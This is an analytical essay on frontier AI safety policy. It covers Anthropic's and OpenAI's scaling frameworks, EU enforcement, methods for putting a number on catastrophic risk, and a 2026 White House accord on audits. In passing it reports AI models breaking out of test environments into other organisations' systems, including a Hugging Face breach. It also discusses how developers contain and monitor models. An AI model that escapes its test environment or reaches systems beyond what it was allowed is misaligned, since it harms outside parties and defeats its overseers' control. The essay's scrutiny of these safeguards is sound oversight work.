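For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", in the words of the October 2024 update. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds for the existing safeguards to suffice. If the model had passed a threshold, the company first had to put the next set of safeguards in place and confirm with a further assessment that the model did not need still stronger ones.

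Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates the company's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of these measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main additions are Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all the company's deployed models.

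The case for this change is that a pause by one company may not reduce the danger. If a rival is a few weeks behind, it will soon release a similar model, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the company that paused will have less influence over what happens next. The case against it is that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among the actions he thinks conflict with Anthropic's reputation for caution. He wrote, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how it uses models internally.

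Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin at length with a list of his own, which included the company's position on SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, its strict filtering of biology questions, and its delay of a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that Anthropic lost a great deal through these decisions, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint, because the company could have made each decision differently without breaking a rule.

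The condition about a competitor's lead could also mean that Anthropic's policy almost never calls for a pause. Amodei has observed that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and a lead that small may not count as significant.

### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told the American securities regulator that it had met the AI research threshold in its revised policy. It based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

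Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Including expected doublings is sensible because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is already over. Anthropic concedes in its filings that it has failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

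METR had looked into the same question using confidential data from Anthropic. In August, the company's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

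The two answers were very close. Suppose an index of model capability would rise by 10 points a year at the baseline pace. The threshold is then 20 points a year, and a factor of 1.97 gives a rise of 19.7 points. If the true baseline were 9.8 points, the same rise would be slightly more than double the baseline, and Anthropic would have crossed its threshold in July. Since the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help, nobody could measure it to within 2%.

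Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information from METR's published review, including forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence behind the November determination. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but withholding the information means the public has to take the company's word for whether it has met its own limit.

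Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Under its policy, meeting it leads to more monitoring and reporting but does not require the company to slow down. On 30 November, however, the company announced a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, reports from the essay that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

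Press accounts of the essay describe the delay differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Pausing release limits what customers can do with a model, while delaying training slows the growth of capability itself, including inside the company. On either account, the company chose to do it. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, a right it would have had without any policy.

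Anthropic also keeps adjusting the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for a dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 it was finding it difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold, because this required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.1, in April, clarified that "doubling" refers to model capabilities, not researcher productivity. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

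Some of these changes were clarifications and others responded to what the company had learned from testing, so the number of versions does not prove that the limits became looser. It does show a weakness in limits that a company both writes and applies. As a model approaches a limit, the company learns more about whether the limit is set correctly, but it also stands to gain more by moving it. The Code also allows updates, but signatories must record how and why they made each one and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

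### OpenAI releases a model at its highest level

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in another model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, and said it was publishing the news because it thought it important to be open with the public and security experts.

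OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the two developments as reasons to strengthen its monitoring and containment of models at every stage of training. The company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power OpenAI needs. That increase is some evidence that the threshold changed how the company worked, though the breach would probably have led to tighter monitoring even without a framework.

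On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model placed at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, 27 days after first raising the possibility. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI justifies the release partly by arguing that the skills that help an attacker find a flaw also help the system's owner repair it first.

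The release did not break OpenAI's framework, which allows the company to release a Critical model if it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how well the refusals withstand attempts to get around them and on whether OpenAI can keep the full version within the small group.

Critics identified this difficulty well before Astra. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. It also described the Critical threshold for cybersecurity as extremely high. A model has now passed that threshold, and outsiders still have no stated level of assurance to check OpenAI's decision against.

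Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because of what its models could now do. There is good reason to rewrite it, because High and Critical are its only levels. Once Astra reached Critical, there was no further cyber threshold for a more capable model to cross. The EU Code would require a company in this position to define a new tier, because a company's tiers must always include one that the model has not reached.

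In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for successive stages of a model's life. Researchers contain models in isolated computing environments, staff closely monitor how models behave inside the company, and further protections against misuse apply once the public has access. The emphasis on the earlier stages follows from the Hugging Face breach, in which the model did harm before any customers used it.

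### How outsiders judge the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has compared the frameworks of eight companies with the Code. It found no published framework at three of them, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The comparison covers documents in force in late 2025, before the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, but several of its findings are relevant to those changes.

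The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described most of their thresholds in words, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not clearly link these descriptions to particular test results. Anthropic had acknowledged that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, such as government safety institutes. The safeguards were equally hard to check, because Anthropic's standard required released models to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse but did not specify how many attempts could succeed.

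xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had done what the institute seemed to be asking for. It set numerical limits, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe to be true. These are acceptance criteria in the full sense. The institute still criticised them, because xAI had tied neither number to a particular way in which harm might occur, and had not specified which safeguards would follow from a breach. A model that lies 49% of the time on the test would pass.

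The comparison therefore does not show that numerical thresholds are better than written descriptions. Anthropic's description of a dangerous capability reflects the harm more directly but is difficult to test, while xAI's percentages are easy to test but give the public little information about the danger. Meta's framework is the clearest about consequences. Under it, Meta withholds a model that could significantly help with a listed catastrophe and halts development of one that could uniquely enable it.

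The institute also read OpenAI's April 2025 framework as requiring a halt in development at the Critical level. In 2026 the halt was partial and temporary. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its safeguards and then released the model, so the framework did not keep a Critical model in the laboratory indefinitely.

The institute compared companies against a wording of Measure 4.1 that calls for "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", while the final Code calls for measurable tiers and a justification of how the company uses them. Companies could therefore do badly in the comparison and still meet the Code as published. Other assessors reach a similar view of how much the companies decide for themselves. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security standard and new "tracked capability levels" in Google's April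 2026 update, but concludes that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

Google DeepMind (2025) says that it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" after a holistic assessment of each model. This describes a procedure but not what the company would find unacceptable. The EU Code of Practice calls for companies to set out both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that its safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", but added that the benefit depends on how many companies adopt the Code.

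### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The AI Office can see more than outside critics can. Companies that follow the Code give it their full frameworks and their reports on each model, including random samples from their tests, and must supply more samples if it asks. If METR's review of Anthropic had gone through this channel, the regulator could have seen the redacted forecasts, but the public would have learned nothing more.

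The AI Office's ability to use this information depends on its staff. In a statement published with the Code and included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said they wanted the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wrote the chapter assuming it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises that threshold or adds a test of capability, its staff could spend much of their time on models far from the frontier.

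The AI Office would also have to decide how to treat a company that followed its own criteria when those criteria were too lenient. The Code lets the Office question the company's justification for its criteria, but a fine for choosing the wrong limit would be harder to defend than a fine for failing to do an assessment. Amodei's November essay proposes more direct control in the United States, where companies would assess the risks before training begins and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. A public official would then make the final judgement that Anthropic and OpenAI made for themselves in 2026.

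## Putting a number on catastrophic risk: four methods and their results

None of the frontier developers' thresholds specifies how likely a catastrophe must be before the company holds a model back. As a hypothetical example, suppose one company's models were estimated to create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-enabled event, such as an engineered epidemic, that kills a million people. To decide whether that risk is acceptable, officials could weigh the expected deaths against the company's benefits, borrow a limit from another industry, ask the public what risk it would accept, or weigh economic growth against human survival. Depending on the method, the risk would be anywhere from easily acceptable to hundreds of millions of times too high.

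### Weighing expected deaths against revenue

A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a million deaths is 100 expected deaths a year. Economists convert expected deaths into money with the value of a statistical life, which is the total a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose values the department updated in March 2026. At that value, the hypothetical risk costs society $1.42 billion a year.

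If the company earns $30 billion a year and officials use its revenue as a rough measure of what society gains, the benefit is about 21 times the expected cost. Revenue is a poor measure because it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay and includes money they would otherwise have spent with a competitor. But the company would still pass if the true benefit were a tenth of its revenue. With the full $30 billion counted as benefit, it would pass until the risk reached about 1 in 470 a year. Ten such companies could each pass at that level while together causing, on average, a million-death catastrophe every 47 years. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, criticises cost-benefit analysis for this lack of an upper limit on risk.

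The monetary value assigned to each death is also debatable. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, a figure taken from road scheme appraisals, and considered higher values appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. It stressed that the figure is not what society or a court would put on a real person's life. The American figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen since because the department adjusts it for prices and real incomes. If analysts also adjusted for income differences between countries, they would assign a lower cost to an epidemic when it killed people in poorer countries.

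Even an official who accepts the $1.42 billion should not conclude that the company can leave the risk alone. The same figure is the most that would be worth spending on safeguards. If safeguards costing $500 million a year would remove the risk entirely, they would be worth buying, however large the revenue. Comparing total costs with total benefits cannot show this, because it only addresses whether the company should operate at all.

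### Borrowing a limit from industry

HSE's limit for major industrial sites is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. Read literally, it would allow the invented risk, which is half as likely at 1 in 10,000. But HSE's example was a chemical works next to a housing estate, where only so many people could die, so the limit did not need to cover a million deaths.

One way to extend the rule is to lower the permitted chance in proportion to the death toll. Engineers plot such limits as FN curves, which give the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. HSE's line allows 50 deaths once in 5,000 years, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. Holding that product constant gives:

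F = 0.01 / N = 0.01 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

The invented risk is 10,000 times higher than this limit. Extending the limit proportionally is a choice, though, and the Netherlands has used a steeper curve, on which a tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted frequency a hundredfold. From HSE's starting point, the Dutch curve would allow a million-death event only once in 2 trillion years.

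The table applies several limits to the same invented risk. The British and American limits come from the regulators already discussed. Under the Swiss limit, which comes from the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, a risk of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable if its probability is above 1 in a billion per year.

| Limit | What it allows | Result for the invented risk |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's 50-death line, read literally | 1 in 5,000 a year | Passes, at half the limit |
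| HSE's "broadly acceptable" risk to an individual | 1 in a million a year for each person | Passes, at about 1 in 80 million if everyone in the world is equally exposed |
| American aviation limit on catastrophic failure, for one system running all year | 1 in 114,000 a year | Fails, 11 times too high |
| HSE's 50-death line, extended in proportion | 1 in 100 million a year | Fails, 10,000 times too high |
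| Swiss 1,000-death limit, extended in proportion | 1 in a trillion a year | Fails, 100 million times too high |
| HSE's 50-death line, extended on the steeper curve | 1 in 2 trillion a year | Fails, 200 million times too high |

The limit for individuals gives such a lenient result because it spreads the danger over 8 billion people. Many regulators use the same limit of 1 in a million a year, according to Koessler and colleagues, and British nuclear regulators apply it to each plant. If all the victims of the hypothetical event lived in Britain, each resident would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 700,000, which is too high to be broadly acceptable but far below the level HSE calls intolerable.

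There are also good reasons to distrust the extended limits. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, directly applicable only to major industrial installations. It doubted that they would suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criteria start from ministers' judgement about the plants at Canvey Island, and extending them to a million deaths multiplies the death toll by 20,000. Even for chemical plants, estimating the risk of multiple deaths raised unresolved technical issues, and HSE's briefing *Societal Risk* records that HSE later asked specialists to advise on them.

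The British line also applies to one site at a time. Britain has about 1,400 major hazard sites, and HSE has estimated that about 50 of them exceed the line. If every site were exactly at the line, the country could expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every three or four years. Frontier models have no equivalent of a site, so officials would have to decide whether a limit of 1 in 100 million applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. With ten companies, a limit for each company would allow ten times as much total risk as the same limit for the whole industry.

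### What the public would accept

Few surveys have asked people how much catastrophic risk from AI they would accept. The clearest figures come from an Australian survey of 933 people, which *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, worked on the survey, and its technical report is titled *Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025* (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

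The survey found that 94% of respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. It also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending human life by 20 years.

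These answers don't settle the invented case. Noetel puts aviation's risk at a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year, and says that, on expert forecasts, the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher. That is about 600,000 deaths a year or more, which roughly fits his image of five Dreamliners crashing every day. He is therefore comparing expected deaths, and the invented risk would meet the aviation standard because it averages 100 deaths a year. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as flying probably weren't thinking of a technology that kills nobody for thousands of years and then a million people at once.

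The 1% question suggests the opposite. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century, so half of the respondents might reject the invented risk even if AI solved climate change. But Noetel's article paraphrases the questions and doesn't give a period for the 1% or define a catastrophe. If respondents were thinking of 1% a year, the invented risk is a hundred times smaller than the one they rejected. If they were thinking of the deaths of a tenth of humanity, a million deaths is a much smaller disaster.

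The delay question does not measure the highest risk people would accept either, because somebody who prefers 0.5% to 5% may still think 0.5% far too high. As Noetel describes it, the question also gave the years of delay but did not mention anything people would lose by waiting, such as new medicines. To find that limit, a survey could fix the benefit, the death toll and the period, and then lower the risk step by step until each respondent accepted it.

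Trust probably affects the answers as well. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Under HSE's framework, an activity can count as intolerable if most people doubt that those in charge will always follow the precautions, even when experts consider those precautions adequate.

### Trading growth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. In the simplest version of his model, each year of using AI raises consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ that everyone dies. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. This version assumes that everyone is alike and leaves out later generations.

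Using AI for T years multiplies consumption per person, c, by e^(gT) and leaves a chance of e^(−δT) that humanity survives. Economists call the well-being that people get from consumption utility, u(c), and the model sets it at zero after extinction. Society then chooses T to make this as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here c₀ is consumption today. At the best stopping point, the gain from a little more growth equals the loss from a little more risk, which happens when:

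u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives while life itself is worth more. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the right side is 10, and society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

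How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The constant ū makes life worth living, and when γ is 1 the second term becomes ln c. If x is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln x when γ is 1, 7x − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5x² − 0.5 when γ is 3. Setting each of these equal to g/δ gives the table below. The last two columns show the results of the same rule for a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk, treating the invented event as if it killed everyone.

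| Curvature (γ) | Years of use at 1% a year | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted | Years of use at 1 in 10,000 a year | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | about 9,900 | 63% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% | 25 | 0.25% |

With the same growth and the same 1% danger, raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the extinction risk that society should accept from one in three to about one in 23, because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Under the same assumptions, a society offered unlimited wealth in a single gamble should accept any risk short of certain extinction if γ is 1, but at most a 14% chance if γ is 2 and about 8% if γ is 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the same qualitative conclusion in a related model, where faster growth is worth much less once curvature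 exceeds 1.

The invented risk passes easily at all three values of γ. Even if the event killed everyone, society should start using AI if it added more than 0.06 percentage points a year to growth, six times the yearly risk. Since the event would kill only about one person in 8,000, the growth needed to justify it is about 8,000 times smaller.

Nobody has measured γ for a choice like this. Economists estimate it from how people save, or from how they behave when their income is at risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges that applying such an estimate to extinction assumes an individual's willingness to shift consumption over time also determines humanity's willingness to accept existential risk. That is a large assumption to use in justifying a one-in-three gamble. The 10% growth rate is also speculative, since no rich country has grown that fast for long.

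Jones also considers longer life, a benefit that matters even to a society with high curvature. People who already have plenty gain little from consuming more, but they still gain from not dying. Suppose an average person has a 1% chance of dying this year and AI medicine cuts that by a tenth. Their chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as large as an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills people every year but saves many more by powering homes, lifts and life-support machines.

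In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much reducing the risk is worth. At the current US value of a statistical life, a person should be willing to pay $142,000 to remove a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Someone who accepts the risk of fast AI growth under Jones's first model can therefore still support very heavy spending on safety.

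### Why the results are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from whose losses the calculation includes. The company cannot lose more than it is worth. If that is $300 billion, a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of ruin costs its owners $30 million a year, while the same risk costs society $1.42 billion a year. An owner who counted only the company's losses would spend about a fiftieth of what the loss to society justifies. Jones's model includes everybody alive but measures the event by the share of humanity it kills, so a million deaths has little effect on the result. The extended industrial limit uses the number of deaths, and a million is 20,000 times HSE's starting point of 50.

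The methods also differ in how they treat the size of a disaster. Cost-benefit analysis treats a hundred separate deaths every year the same as a million deaths once in 10,000 years. Many people think the single disaster is worse. One practical argument for this view is that an epidemic on that scale could overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths that the estimate omits. The opposing argument is that separate deaths matter just as much, and that a regulator who spends heavily to avoid spectacular accidents may neglect ordinary ones. In the invented case, giving each death in the disaster more than 21 times the usual weight would reverse the cost-benefit result.

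Analysts usually discount future gains and losses, counting them for less the further away they are, so timing matters when the harm comes later than the benefit. The invented revenue and the invented risk fall in the same year, so discounting doesn't change how they compare. But if a model sold this year helped somebody build a weapon that killed people 20 years later, discounting at 3% a year would count those deaths at about 55% of their value, and discounting at 7% would count them at 26%. Koessler and colleagues raise a related problem with limits that cover only 12 months, which suit a company's business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

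Finally, the benefits and the deaths may fall on different people. The company gets the revenue and its customers get most of the other benefit, but an epidemic would also kill people who have never used AI. Some safety rules protect particular groups for this reason. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals or prisons. Economists can instead give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person than to one that goes to a rich person. The Biden administration included such weights when it revised the American government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and the Trump administration revoked the revision. Viscusi (2025), in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, expects that any Republican administration would have done the same, because the changes made it easier for regulations to pass. The choice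 of method is political and can change with the government.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and most chose capabilities. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting capability thresholds seem to consider whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe but not how likely that is, which can make a threshold stricter than the danger justifies. They propose letting a risk threshold inform the capability thresholds so that companies also take likelihood into account.

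A risk model links the two by mapping the steps from a capability to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt this and that each has a 10% chance of completing each step. Each group then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five, so the yearly risk from ten groups is 1 in 10,000, the same as in the invented case.

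A model that doubled an attacker's chance of success at one of the five steps would double the total risk, and one that doubled it at all five would raise the risk 32-fold, to about 1 in 310. A company with a risk limit of 1 in 5,000 could therefore set its capability threshold at the point where a model doubles the chance of success at any one step, or raises it by 15% at every step. Evaluators can test for such an increase by giving a laboratory task to people with and without the model, but they could not test directly for a 1 in 5,000 chance of an epidemic.

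Critics object that nobody knows the probabilities that go into such a chain, which Koessler and colleagues call the main argument against risk thresholds. Past data are scarce, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. Small errors at each step also multiply. In the example, the yearly risk would be 1 in 320,000 if the true chance at every step were 5%, and 1 in 310 if it were 20%, a thousandfold difference. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but assessors who share a wrong assumption will make the same mistake at every step.

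Expert estimates vary just as widely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* collected judgements from more than 270 specialists. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study's definition of catastrophic includes more than a million deaths. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, or 200 times the invented risk. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be an 85% chance of at least one such catastrophe by late 2030. Because the risks overlap, the combined chance is lower, but still far above the lowest forecast Noetel cites, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100.

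Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* found that forecasters who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI thought AI would be so entangled with everything else that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw substantial dangers that did not depend on AI. To deal with this, Koessler and colleagues would write rules on causation into the threshold. A limit could cover only harm that would not have happened without the model and that follows directly from its development or use. It could also apply to the increase in risk that the model causes rather than the total risk, though companies would then have to agree on the baseline.

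Newer research aims to make the estimates easier to check. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, say that current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. They adapt a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries in which assessors work through the possible routes to harm and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six dangers, including cyberattacks and the sudden or gradual loss of control over AI. Neither approach supplies the missing data, but both allow an outsider to find and dispute a weak step in the reasoning, which is impossible with a single overall percentage.

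Long before frontier AI, HSE similarly warned that numerical risk estimates for industrial plants can mislead when used by themselves, and advised combining them with engineering judgement. Koessler and colleagues also want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. A company that crossed a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have veto power, or run further tests with outside evaluators.

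Companies have an incentive to underestimate risk. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step, so that no one assessor controls the total. They also expect that regulators may have to make their own estimates. The reports that companies send the AI Office under the EU's Code of Practice would give it some of the information it needs to do so.

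Poor estimates do less damage to some decisions than the objection implies. In the worked example, the risk could lie anywhere from 1 in 320,000 to 1 in 310 a year. Even the lowest figure is about 300 times the industrial limit of 1 in 100 million, so the company would exceed that limit even with better data. Nearly the whole range falls below the cost-benefit limit of 1 in 470. A more precise estimate of the risk would therefore do little to help officials choose between the two limits.

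## The White House accord and the labs' standards authority: what an auditor should check

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies promised to arrange for outside auditors to assess their safety controls, but did not agree on a standard for the auditors to apply.

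### What the six companies signed

The accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). First, each company will set up internal controls that track its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely their behaviour matches what the developers intended) during training and after release. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board will receive all the reports and make sure that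 managers deal with the problems.

The wording about computer systems reflects recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. If a model under test does this again, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm, and the board committee should see that engineers close the gap. The internal team and the auditor should already have tested that alarm. The four layers suit this kind of incident because everyone agrees that it is a failure. They are less useful when a model behaves as its developers intended but may be too capable to release safely.

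The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Voluntary promises have a precedent in the US, since President Biden obtained a set from AI companies in 2023. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions unanswered.

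Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

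On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. An early start can help, because an experienced auditor may notice that a planned control cannot be tested. But the companies will write the standards, and the board committees may meet before any auditor has had time to report.

### What would the auditor compare the controls with?

An auditor could check whether a company's controls work, whether the company follows its own rules, or whether those rules are strict enough. For example, xAI's rule is that its models should give dishonest answers less than half the time on the MASK test. An auditor checking controls would confirm that staff ran the test properly and that a bad result reached the people who decide on release. An auditor checking compliance would confirm that xAI never released a model that scored 50% or worse. Neither would have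 grounds to object to a model that lied 49% of the time, because neither is checking whether the limit is strict enough.

The auditor would need authority to judge the limit itself in order to object to it. The accord provides only for checking that controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. There is a reasonable case for such a narrow task. Financial auditors check a company's accounts without deciding whether its business is too risky, and their reports are useful partly because they cover only what the auditors can verify.

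Nobody has established how to verify that a frontier model is safe enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined a proposal for federal oversight that relied on third-party audits. It found that the audits would need evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and a body of certified assessors, none of which existed yet. An auditor who had to judge now whether a model is safe enough would often be guessing. But if auditors check only whether controls work, the public may read a clean report as a judgement that the model is safe.

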